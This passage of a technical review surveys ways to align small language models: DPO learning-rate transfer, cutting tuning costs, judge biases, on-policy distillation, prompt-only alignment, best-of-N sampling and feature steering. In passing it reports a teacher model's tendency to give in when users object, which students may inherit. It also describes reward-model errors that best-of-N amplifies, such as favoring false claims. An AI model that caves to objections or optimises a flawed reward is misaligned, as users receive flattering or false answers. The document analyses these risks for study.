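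The table gives the best learning rate, in millionths, at each model size. "Fixed tests" are seven benchmarks scored without a judge, including GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA. The last column is the regret, over all eleven benchmarks, from choosing the best of the nine shared settings on Olmo 3's pairs and then using it on UltraFeedback.

| Qwen3 model | Best for chat | Best for fixed tests | Regret on UltraFeedback |
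|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8 | 4 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 0.4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 0.4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 0.4 | 4 | 1.00 |

Larger models tended to need lower learning rates for chat, but Mahadik and colleagues do not offer this as a rule for other sizes. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's best overall setting gave a regret of almost exactly 1 on the 4-billion model, while the 0.6-billion model's gave only 0.29 on the 8-billion model, despite a much larger difference in size. Many of the best values were also at the edge of the grid, including the β of 0.01 that was best in most cases, so the true optimum may be outside it.

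Good settings transferred worst when the dataset changed. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best shared setting on Olmo 3's pairs was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback, and vice versa. The content of the data may not be the only cause. UltraFeedback has fewer than a quarter as many pairs, so each run took 469 steps instead of 2,031, and a shorter run may need larger steps to get as far. The study did not separate the two explanations.

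*Olmo 3* also suggests that the best learning rate depends on the data, but not that it depends on model size. After separate sweeps, its team chose nearly the same learning rate for the 7-billion-parameter Think model (0.08 millionths) and the 32-billion-parameter one (0.07 millionths). For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which trained on different pairs with much shorter answers, it chose 1 millionth, more than twelve times as high.

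There is less evidence on other model families. Mahadik and colleagues trained only three Llama models, from two releases. The settings ranked similarly on the smallest Llama and Qwen3 models, but the rankings on the two larger pairs were negatively correlated (−0.67 and −0.40). A published setting is still a sensible center for a search, provided the group tries values well above and below it.

### Stopping most runs at 30%

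If the group has to tune settings on the target model, it can still avoid finishing every run. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after 600 steps, about 30% of a run, with the final ranking over all eleven benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the settings that ranked first after 600 steps also ranked first at the end.

If a full run takes one unit of compute, training nine settings to the end takes 9 units. Training all nine to 30% takes 2.7 units, and finishing the best one adds 0.7, for a total of 3.4, or 62% less. The table converts these figures into H100-hours, using the average H100-hours per training run at each model size and excluding evaluation.

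| Qwen3 model | Correlation of early and final rankings | One full run | Nine full runs | Nine to 30%, one finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.85 | 23 | 211 | 80 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.90 | 32 | 284 | 107 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 99 | 894 | 338 |
| 8 billion | 0.76 | 105 | 947 | 358 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 | 165 | 1,487 | 562 |

The shortcut is riskiest at 14 billion parameters, where it also saves the most. Among nine settings, a correlation of 0.63 means a setting typically moves about two places between the early and final rankings, compared with about one place at 0.90. The early leader could easily finish third. Finishing the runs for the top three settings instead of only the leader takes 4.8 units, little more than half of what nine full runs take, and seems a reasonable precaution for a model of this size.

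Stopping even earlier is riskier. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat scores was only 0.08 after about 20% of training, compared with 0.72 at 30%.

The early scores came from runs scheduled to lower the learning rate over the whole pass. Copying the method therefore requires planning each run at full length, pausing it at 30% and saving the optimizer state so that it can resume. For full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters, that takes about 112 GB of disk space per paused run, or roughly a terabyte for nine. Restarting the best run from scratch instead of resuming it raises the total to 3.7 units and, with a new random seed, may produce a different model from the one that looked best.

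Software can also use earlier results to choose which settings to try. Mahadik and colleagues simulated four such search methods by interpolating between their finished runs. With a budget equal to about 16 full runs, the most consistent method beat random search in all four versions of the simulation. With a budget of about two full runs, none did, because the methods had hardly any results to learn from. A group that can do only a few runs may as well use a simple grid.

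### Evaluation as a share of the bill

Evaluation took 3,395 H100-hours, or 29% of the study's total. The share was much higher for small models and small datasets. On Olmo 3's pairs, evaluating the 0.6-billion-parameter models took 410 H100-hours, compared with 234 for training them. On UltraFeedback, evaluation made up 47% of the total across all sizes.

Much of this came from scoring every checkpoint on eleven benchmarks, partly with two judges. A group that uses the 30% shortcut needs about ten evaluations instead of a hundred. At 8 billion parameters, the study's totals imply very roughly one to three GPU-hours of evaluation per checkpoint, so ten evaluations would add 10 to 30 GPU-hours to the 358 for training. Evaluation can take longer for models that reason at length. *Olmo 3* reports that evaluation, merging and checking took about 12 hours after a 36-hour SFT sweep, partly because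 its Think models write long answers.

### How far to trust the judges

Four of the eleven benchmarks use a language model as a judge: Elo, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Mahadik and colleagues had two open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, judge the same answers. For models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the two judges' rankings of the nine shared settings by combined score had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion, the correlation was −0.27, possibly because the answers were too similar to tell apart reliably. The judges agreed less on individual benchmarks than on the combined score. On MT-Bench, for instance, their correlation for the 14-billion-parameter model was only 0.45.

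A Qwen judge may favor Qwen models, a bias known as self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to give higher scores to models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges do not. Such differences are hard to interpret because a family's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality. Self-preference is less of a problem for tuning because all the candidates are versions of the same model, so a general preference for Qwen would raise every score by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged. It could still inflate the Elo ratings, which come from comparisons with other developers' models.

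Length bias is more worrying here, because the learning rate and β can affect how much longer the answers become. A judge that likes long answers could then systematically favor certain settings, and a second judge with the same taste would agree. The evidence on how strong this bias is in current judges is mixed:

- In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided comparisons, with an average difference of only 13 to 14 words. Some of the longer summaries may have been better.
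- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks.
- *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones.

One result for Llama 3.1 8B may reflect this problem. Elo, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench ranked the settings almost identically, but AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all three, at between −0.17 and −0.42. Mahadik and colleagues suspect that its format is the cause, because the judge answers with a single token and gives no reasons. Another possible explanation is that AlpacaEval 2 is the only one of the four whose reported score corrects for length.

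Human raters can settle some of these doubts at moderate cost. At a dollar each, 200 comparisons between two finalists cost $200 and give a win rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is enough to confirm a gap like the one between the best and worst settings at 4 billion parameters, but not to detect a 20-point Elo difference, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

### Chat scores against fixed tests

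Even with perfect judges, someone tuning DPO would have to choose which abilities to favor. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best learning rate for the fixed tests was ten times the best one for chat. Settings that scored well on one of the four chat benchmarks tended to score well on the others, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size. Scores on the fixed tests were barely correlated with each other, with averages between −0.10 and 0.27. Mahadik and colleagues do not conclude that the fixed tests are bad, since the tests measure different abilities and a setting can help one while harming another.

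A group therefore has to decide what its users need before it looks at any scores. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team preferred a final checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning to ones with the highest chat scores. In the published results for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 69.7 to 59.8 between DPO and the end of reinforcement learning, while the MATH score rose from 86.6 to 93.4. That is probably a good trade for a homework tutor, but it may not be for a companion to practice conversation with.

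### The bill of a large open project

*Olmo 3* gives an unusually detailed account of what a well-funded open project spends. Training the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine:

- SFT took about two days, including the sweep of learning rates and evaluation.
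- A full sweep of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each one. In practice it stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable.
- Reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which the team lost to technical problems.

After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That comes to about 113,000 GPU-hours, nearly ten times the total for the whole study by Mahadik and colleagues. In the 32-billion-parameter runs, 20 of the 28 machines only generated answers.

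The 56 days do not include developing the recipe, which the team did mostly on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Lambert estimates that this development takes 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs. For a single DPO run on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which takes 105 GPU-hours, that would be 1,050 to 10,500 GPU-hours, or $2,100 to $21,000. Mahadik and colleagues passed the lower end by studying just two settings of one training stage, which took 2,078 GPU-hours on that model and dataset, about 20 times as many as one run. Lambert recommends starting with about ten learning rates over a wide range for a new base model, then searching a narrower range and repeating the best few settings with different random seeds.

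A small group can reduce these costs most by using less data. On UltraFeedback, training the 8-billion-parameter model with all nine settings took 169 H100-hours, or about $340. Stopping eight of those runs 30% of the way through would have cut the total to about 64 hours. Using less data doesn't necessarily make the model worse. The Olmo 3 team found that performance rose up to a certain amount of DPO training and then declined, so it tuned the number of preference pairs along with the learning rate.

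## On-policy distillation: a teacher that scores every word of the student's answers

In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an answer and a second model (the teacher) scores every token of it, which shows the student where a long answer went wrong. DPO learns from only one comparison per pair of answers, and reinforcement learning usually gets only one score per answer. On-policy distillation dates from 2023, but it became widespread after Alibaba used it for its small Qwen3 models in 2025. Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek and NVIDIA have since used it to combine several specialist models into one.

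### From a student's answer to an update

A training step has three parts:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the software records the probability that the student gave each token.
2. The teacher processes the finished answer in a single pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each of those tokens after the same preceding text.
3. The trainer raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and lowers the others.

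The aim is to reduce the reverse KL divergence at every position:

KL(π ‖ q) = E[log π(y|c) − log q(y|c)].

Here π is the student, q is the teacher, and c is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. The average is over next tokens y drawn from the student.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the student writes "It's Sydney." Treated as three tokens, the answer might receive these scores:

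| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.47 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The update uses the last column as the advantage. It makes "It's" a little more likely and "Sydney" much less likely, and leaves the probability of the full stop unchanged. The estimated divergence, averaged over the three tokens, is (−0.47 + 3.00 + 0) / 3, or 0.84. Plain reinforcement learning would give the whole answer one low score and make all three tokens less likely.

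The update lowers the score of the wrong answer but doesn't single out "Canberra" as the right one. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that lowering one token's score raises the others in proportion to the student's current probabilities. If the student gives "Melbourne" 0.30 and "Canberra" 0.05, Melbourne's score at first rises six times as much, until the student writes "Melbourne" and the teacher marks it down too. This method can hardly teach a student an answer that it almost never produces, so most recipes begin with SFT on the teacher's answers.

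SFT also provides a target for every token, but only in texts the teacher wrote. A student that makes an early mistake in its own answer ends up in a situation its training never covered, and then makes more mistakes. SFT also minimizes the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's tokens and pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL lets a small student settle on one of the teacher's ways of answering.

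### Qwen3's small models

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two training phases for the student models, which are those with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and one larger model. The students first trained on answers from bigger Qwen3 models. They then wrote their own answers and learned to match the token probabilities of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the Qwen team compared this second phase with reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

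| Qwen3 8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT on teachers' answers | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, distillation would cost $3,600 and reinforcement learning about $36,000. Both figures cover only the last phase, on mathematics and programming prompts. They leave out the training of the teacher, which went through two stages of reinforcement learning. Elsewhere, the Qwen team says that distillation takes a tenth of the GPU-hours of the full four-stage process used for the largest models.

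The released models' scores say more about ordinary requests. These are for answers without written reasoning:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 (a teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 54.5 | 68.2 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 36.9 | 66.2 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 92.8 |

Students with at least 4 billion parameters follow checkable instructions about as well as the 32-billion-parameter model, but judged chat quality falls much faster as the models get smaller. The Qwen team doesn't report how much the on-policy phase contributed to these results. A final stage of reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 78.4 to 83.2. Some of the rewards in that stage came from a model trained on human preferences, so those preferences influence the students only through their teacher.

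### The replication and its cost figures

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, repeated the mathematics experiment. SFT on 400,000 examples brought Qwen3 8B Base to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of distillation then raised it to 70%. The team estimated by extrapolation that SFT alone would need about 2 million examples to reach 70%.

Distillation took 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, about half of them for the teacher. The additional SFT would have taken 15 × 10²⁰, nine times as many, or about 30 times as many if someone also had to generate the examples. Both ratios exclude training on the first 400,000 examples, which took another 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Including that training on both sides lowers the first ratio from nine to about 3.5.

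For the reinforcement learning side of this comparison, the team used Qwen's figure of 17,920 GPU-hours instead of running the training itself. It judged that figure similar to the cost of the 2-million-example SFT run. The team used Qwen3 8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model assumed in the cost figures. Qwen3 8B is a product of Qwen's distillation, so the student learned from a finished model with the same architecture and pretraining as its own.

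A separate experiment compared the two methods more directly. The team trained the base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model, which matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. This saves a lot of training for a group that can download a suitable teacher, but someone still has to do the reinforcement learning first.

### Restoring instruction-following in a company assistant

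The replication's other main experiment is closer to what a small organization might need. Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and followed instructions well. Qwen3 8B already followed instructions, so the team trained it further on the documents, then tested its knowledge with questions about them.

| Qwen3 8B | Questions about documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
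| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone more than doubled the knowledge score but lowered the IFEval score by 40 points. To limit this loss, the team mixed in chat data, which it made by having the original Qwen3 8B answer Tülu 3's prompts. This preserved most of the instruction-following ability, but no proportion of chat data kept the IFEval score at its original 85%. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost instruction-following ability.

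The team then distilled from the original Qwen3 8B into the 70/30 model, using Tülu 3's prompts and no documents. IFEval rose to 83%. The remaining two-point gap is about 11 of the test's 541 prompts and could easily be chance.

The chat data didn't achieve this by itself, even though it came from the same original model. To find out why, the team ran SFT on Qwen3 32B with that model's own answers, and its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. This is probably because any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so each update moves the model a little. The fixed answers then no longer match what the model would write, and the error grows. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays the same, so the training corrects this drift.

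It is more surprising that the new knowledge survived, because the teacher had scored only 18% on the document questions. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took JustRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, and used its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost the entire improvement. The prompts probably explain the difference. Li and colleagues used mathematics problems, where the old model's habits conflicted with the new skill, while the company assistant's prompts were unrelated to the documents. A group restoring an assistant should therefore keep prompts about its new subject out of the distillation stage, or at least test its knowledge before and after.

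The team doesn't report distilling into the documents-only model, so it is unclear whether the method can repair a drop to 45%. They also don't report how many GPU-hours the experiment took. IFEval was the only measure of the assistant's behavior, and nobody asked employees whether they preferred the restored version.

Other work supports the general approach. Hugging Face reports that GLM-5's developers ended its training with distillation from an earlier checkpoint to recover skills lost earlier in training. *RAFT* (2026) uses the original instruction-tuned model as a teacher while the student learns a new field. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model trained on programming problems forgot less with on-policy distillation than with SFT on the same teacher's successful answers.

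The choice of loss and teachers still matters. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the reverse-KL version of the method scored higher than the original model on IFEval and Arena-Hard, while the forward-KL version scored lower. *UP-MOPD* (2026) combined medical and general teachers and found signs that ordinary distillation weakens instruction-following. Its modified method scored 81.0 on IFEval, compared with 77.8 for ordinary distillation, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

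Distillation can also teach instruction-following to a model that has had no alignment training. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports using Qwen3 4B Instruct to teach the 1.7-billion-parameter base model. The student's IFEval score rose from 15.6 to 59.8 after 250 steps. At 104 seconds per step on two H100s, that is about 14 GPU-hours, or $29 at $2 an hour. The researchers also tried cutting answers off at random points and giving more weight to the later tokens that remained, so that a token with a one-in-four chance of being reached counted four times. The score was about the same (60.1), and each step took 80 seconds instead of 104. The training prompts came from a collection made for instruction-following, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of requests.

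### Which teachers work

A model with higher test scores isn't always a better teacher. Li and colleagues tried two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The first was JustRL, which other researchers had made from the student model. It helped the student close more than 80% of the gap between the student and JustRL. The second, a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family, scored slightly higher than JustRL but didn't improve the student.

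They conclude that a good teacher must reason similarly to the student and have learned something the student's training didn't include. A larger model trained on the same data may not meet the second condition. An earlier version of the student, as in the assistant experiment, meets both if the student has since lost a skill.

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven pairs of models. Students closed 71% and 77% of the gap to teachers made by training copies of the students with reinforcement learning, but only 13% to 48% of the gap to larger teachers.

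The two studies got different results from training a poorly matched student on the teacher's answers before distillation. In Li and colleagues' study, training on 200,000 answers clearly improved the distillation. Zhao and colleagues tried this on two teacher-student pairs and got accuracies of 40.2% and 22.6%, compared with 42.7% and 22.7% without it. SFT may have had less to add there because both students had already been through post-training, whereas Li and colleagues' student had only been pretrained. Li and colleagues also got better results by copying the prompt format from the teacher's training, which takes almost no effort.

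A group can often spot a poor match between teacher and student early by tracking what share of the student's 16 most likely tokens are also among the teacher's 16 most likely. This share rose from 72% to 91% in a successful run but hardly moved in a failing one.

Even a good teacher becomes less useful late in a long answer. Li and colleagues let a teacher take over unfinished solutions from a student. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. This matters less for ordinary chat. The instruction-following answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment averaged only 710 tokens.

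### Scoring all the answers in advance

The standard method needs the teacher throughout training. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) instead has the student write one answer per prompt after SFT, runs the teacher over these answers once, and stores the resulting probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, this reduced the compute from 120 GPU-hours to 30: 10 for writing the answers, 4 for scoring them and 16 for training. Neither total appears to include the SFT stage.

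The student reached 69.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 68.5% for the standard method and 63.7% after SFT. Because the teacher doesn't need to stay in memory during training, Wu and colleagues could also use this approach to train a 30-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight H100s, where the standard method ran out of memory.

The same teacher has to supply both the SFT answers and the scores. With two different teachers, the AIME result fell by up to 6.8 points, compared with 3.7 for the standard method. Many public SFT datasets come from models that a group wouldn't choose as its teacher, so the group may have to generate new examples. The 30 hours don't include the time this takes.

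Stored scores can also fail outside mathematics and programming. In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions through several rounds of searching.

| Training, with Qwen3 32B as teacher | Average score (F1) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.2 | not given |
| Then standard on-policy distillation | 48.4 | 146.0 |
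| Then Lightning OPD | 42.1 | 13.6 |
| Then DistOPD | 49.5 | 13.8 |

Lightning OPD stores one probability per position, for the token the student wrote. If that probability is lower than the student's, the student can match it by becoming less certain in general, without moving toward the token the teacher prefers. Sun and colleagues' DistOPD also stores the probabilities of other likely tokens at selected positions, which removed the problem with almost no extra overhead. None of these experiments tested everyday chat, so a group using stored scores for an assistant should compare the result with its SFT model.

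### Very large teachers

Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (2026) presents a free tool for distilling from teachers with more than 100 billion parameters. The teacher runs on a separate server and returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The 40-fold speedup comes mainly from having the student write 64 answers at once instead of one at a time, which cut the time from 80 seconds to 2. The server still needs enough memory to hold the teacher, which is over 400 GB for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

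The larger, more expensive teacher had little advantage in Hugging Face's own test. With it, a 4-billion-parameter student gained more than 39 points on AIME 2025, but the student did about equally well with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student's score on a set of difficult science questions also fell by about 10% with the larger teacher.

In another example, about behavior rather than mathematics, a small Gemma model refused to explain how to make a fire, while its teacher, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, gave safety warnings and instructions. After 150 steps of distillation on survival questions, the small model explained it too. But its answer listed black rocks among the things to set alight with a magnifying glass, so it had learned the teacher's willingness to help more reliably than the facts. Hugging Face didn't report whether the model had also become more willing to answer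 requests it should refuse.

### Access, memory and inherited faults

The teacher has to provide probabilities for text that the student wrote. Anyone can get these from a model with open weights, but providers of closed models usually return only the model's own text. A group that wants to use a closed model as a teacher is mostly limited to SFT on its answers, if the terms of use allow it.

The student and teacher normally also need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because the loss compares their probabilities token by token. This favors teachers from the student's own model family. Hugging Face developed a method called GOLD for pairs with different tokenizers.

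The extra memory needed depends on the teacher. A 32-billion-parameter teacher takes 64 GB. If the teacher is an earlier version of an 8-billion-parameter student, it takes 16 GB, or none if the new training used a LoRA adapter that can still be switched off.

The teacher also roughly limits how good the student can get, since a student that matches it exactly has no error left to correct. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to get past this limit by extrapolating from the difference between the teacher and a reference model. For most small groups, the teacher's faults are a more immediate concern. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means the teacher would probably have written something similar. But a student that matches Qwen3 32B's probabilities would presumably also learn its faults, such as its tendency to give in when users object.

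## Alignment without retraining: picking and steering answers as they are produced

DPO, reinforcement learning and distillation all change a model's weights before anyone uses it. A group can also leave the weights unchanged and guide the model's answers during use, by putting examples in the prompt, picking the best of several answers, or adjusting the model's internal activity. This avoids most of the computation needed for training but adds computation to every request.

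### Example prompts in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared pretrained models with their aligned versions token by token. They had an aligned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the pretrained version would have ranked each token. In 77.7% of positions, both versions ranked the same token first, and in 92.2% the aligned model's token was among the pretrained model's top three. The differences were mostly words that set the tone, such as "Thank" and "However", and were concentrated near the start of an answer.

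URIAL was motivated by evidence that a pretrained model might need only a hint about style. It puts a system prompt and three fixed examples, about 1,000 tokens in all, before the user's question. Each example answer opens politely, lists its points and ends with a summary. On the URIAL team's own test set, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat the official chat versions.

That result did not hold up well on other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench and scored the two turns separately.

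| Model | URIAL, turn 1 | URIAL, turn 2 | Official chat version, turn 1 | Official chat version, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL kept up only with the two older chat models, which Lin and colleagues had also tested. Its second-turn answers were weak partly because its examples had only one turn. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more good examples also helped, but the benefit leveled off after 10 to 30 examples.

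Much of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. When the software always chose the most probable token and penalized repetition, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with them. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same small sets of examples that they had put in the prompt. The fine-tuned models scored almost the same on the first turn but clearly better on the second. A handful of good examples in the prompt may therefore be enough for a tool that answers single questions, but a chatbot that has to hold a conversation needs training, or a model that someone else has already trained.

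### Best-of-N and the limit on reward

Best-of-N sampling needs a reward model but no further training of the language model. The language model generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. On average, that answer scores higher than N/(N + 1) of all the answers the model might generate, or about 94% when N = 16.

Picking answers this way also moves the output away from what the model would normally write. According to Mroueh and Nitsure (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, the KL divergence from the original model is at most

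ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16, the KL formula gives ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84. The 94th percentile is a good result if no method could get much more reward at the same KL.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked this out at Apple. Their proof starts from the formula that also leads to DPO, r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z, where π\* is the optimal policy for the KL-limited objective. Averaging the reward over answers from π\*, and then over answers from π₀, gives

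average under π\* = β · KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + β log Z,
average under π₀ = −β · KL(π₀ ‖ π\*) + β log Z.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the unknown Z:

gain in reward = β · [KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π\*)].

Suppose a model gives a good answer with reward 1 half the time and a bad one with reward 0 otherwise. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives the good answer 73.1% of the time, so the average reward rises by 0.231. The KL divergence of the optimal policy from the original model is 0.111, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.120, which together equal the gain of 0.231. No method can raise the average reward more with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.111 or less.

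A group can estimate this limit without training anything by sampling answers from the original model, scoring them, and averaging the scores, with each score r weighted in proportion to exp(r/β). In the example, a reward of 1 has weight 2.72 and a reward of 0 has weight 1, which again gives an average of 0.731. In the Apple experiments, about 1,000 answers per prompt were enough for most of the curve, though the high-KL end needed more.

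If rewards follow a bell curve, the average reward can rise by at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations, which is 1.92 for a KL of 1.84. The best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or 92% of that limit.

### Best-of-N against trained models

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO, GRPO and DPO on two tasks. In the safety task, Zephyr's SFT model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. In the summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts. The team tried 13 to 18 combinations of settings per task for each trained method. They calculated KL for best-of-N with an estimator from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), because the simple formula gives only an upper bound. The table gives the largest reward gain each method reached within the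 range of KL covered by the theory.

| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-N reached about 99% of the limit on both tasks, while the trained methods reached 55% to 77%. Best-of-N also stayed close to the limit at lower KL, so its advantage doesn't depend on a huge N. But the highest gains required almost 10,000 answers per prompt, more than any service could afford to generate.

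The comparison puts DPO at a disadvantage to the other methods because its training does not use the reward model that scores the results. DPO's best settings were also at a corner of the search grid on both tasks, with the lowest β and learning rate for safety and the highest for summaries, so better settings may lie outside the grid. The result shows how much reward a trained model can miss, but the exact size of DPO's shortfall is uncertain.

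### When the reward model is wrong

All of these gains are measured by the reward model's score, so users benefit only if that score reflects what they want. Suppose the score r equals the users' true preference plus an error e. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), which includes a factor of exp(e/β) from the error. A method that pushes harder for reward, with a smaller β, therefore favors overrated answers more. An answer overrated by half a point becomes 1.65 times too likely relative to a correctly scored one when β is 1, and 148 times too likely when β is 0.1.

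The same thing happens in best-of-N as N grows. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a false claim, and the reward model scores those answers above all others. A user who gets a single answer sees the false claim 1% of the time. With best-of-16 this rises to 15%, and with best-of-100 to 63%.

Training on comparisons can leave such errors in place, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between answers that labelers compared. If they compared refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers, a reward model could score every refusal five points too high without increasing its loss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models removes their independent errors. Averaging can't remove errors the models share, and reward models fine-tuned from the same base model often share some. The team did not test these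 results on reward errors in its experiments.

A small group should therefore keep N modest and have people compare the selected answers with ordinary ones.

### DSPA: steering internal features

DSPA (dynamic SAE steering for preference alignment; Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) steers the model's internal activity as it writes and needs no reward model. It uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that translates the numbers inside one layer of a language model into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. Some features correspond to something recognizable, such as polite opening phrases.

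DSPA uses one autoencoder on an early layer to describe the prompt and another on a later layer to steer the answer. It prepares for this by running preference pairs through the unchanged model. For every early feature i and late feature j, it calculates

Aᵢⱼ = average of gᵢ(x) · (share of tokens in y⁺ with feature j active − share in y⁻).

Here gᵢ(x) is 1 if feature i is unusually common in the prompt and 0 otherwise. A negative entry means that feature j is more typical of rejected answers to prompts of this kind.

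For a new request, DSPA then does the following:

1. It finds the 32 early features that are active on the most prompt tokens and adds up their rows of A.
2. It picks the 16 late features with the lowest totals.
3. Whenever one of these is active on a token, it lowers that feature by a fifth of the strongest feature's value, but never below zero.

If the strongest feature has a value of 30 and an unwanted one has 8, the unwanted one drops to 2.

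The researchers started from models trained with SFT on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and took their preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Each cell below gives the MT-Bench score, judged by GPT-4o, followed by the AlpacaEval win rate, judged by a Llama model.

| Model | Start | DSPA, 250 pairs | DPO, 250 pairs | DSPA, about 61,000 | DPO, about 61,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 / 17.5% | 3.95 / 16.8% | 3.91 / 15.4% | 4.39 / 19.3% | 4.36 / 15.8% |
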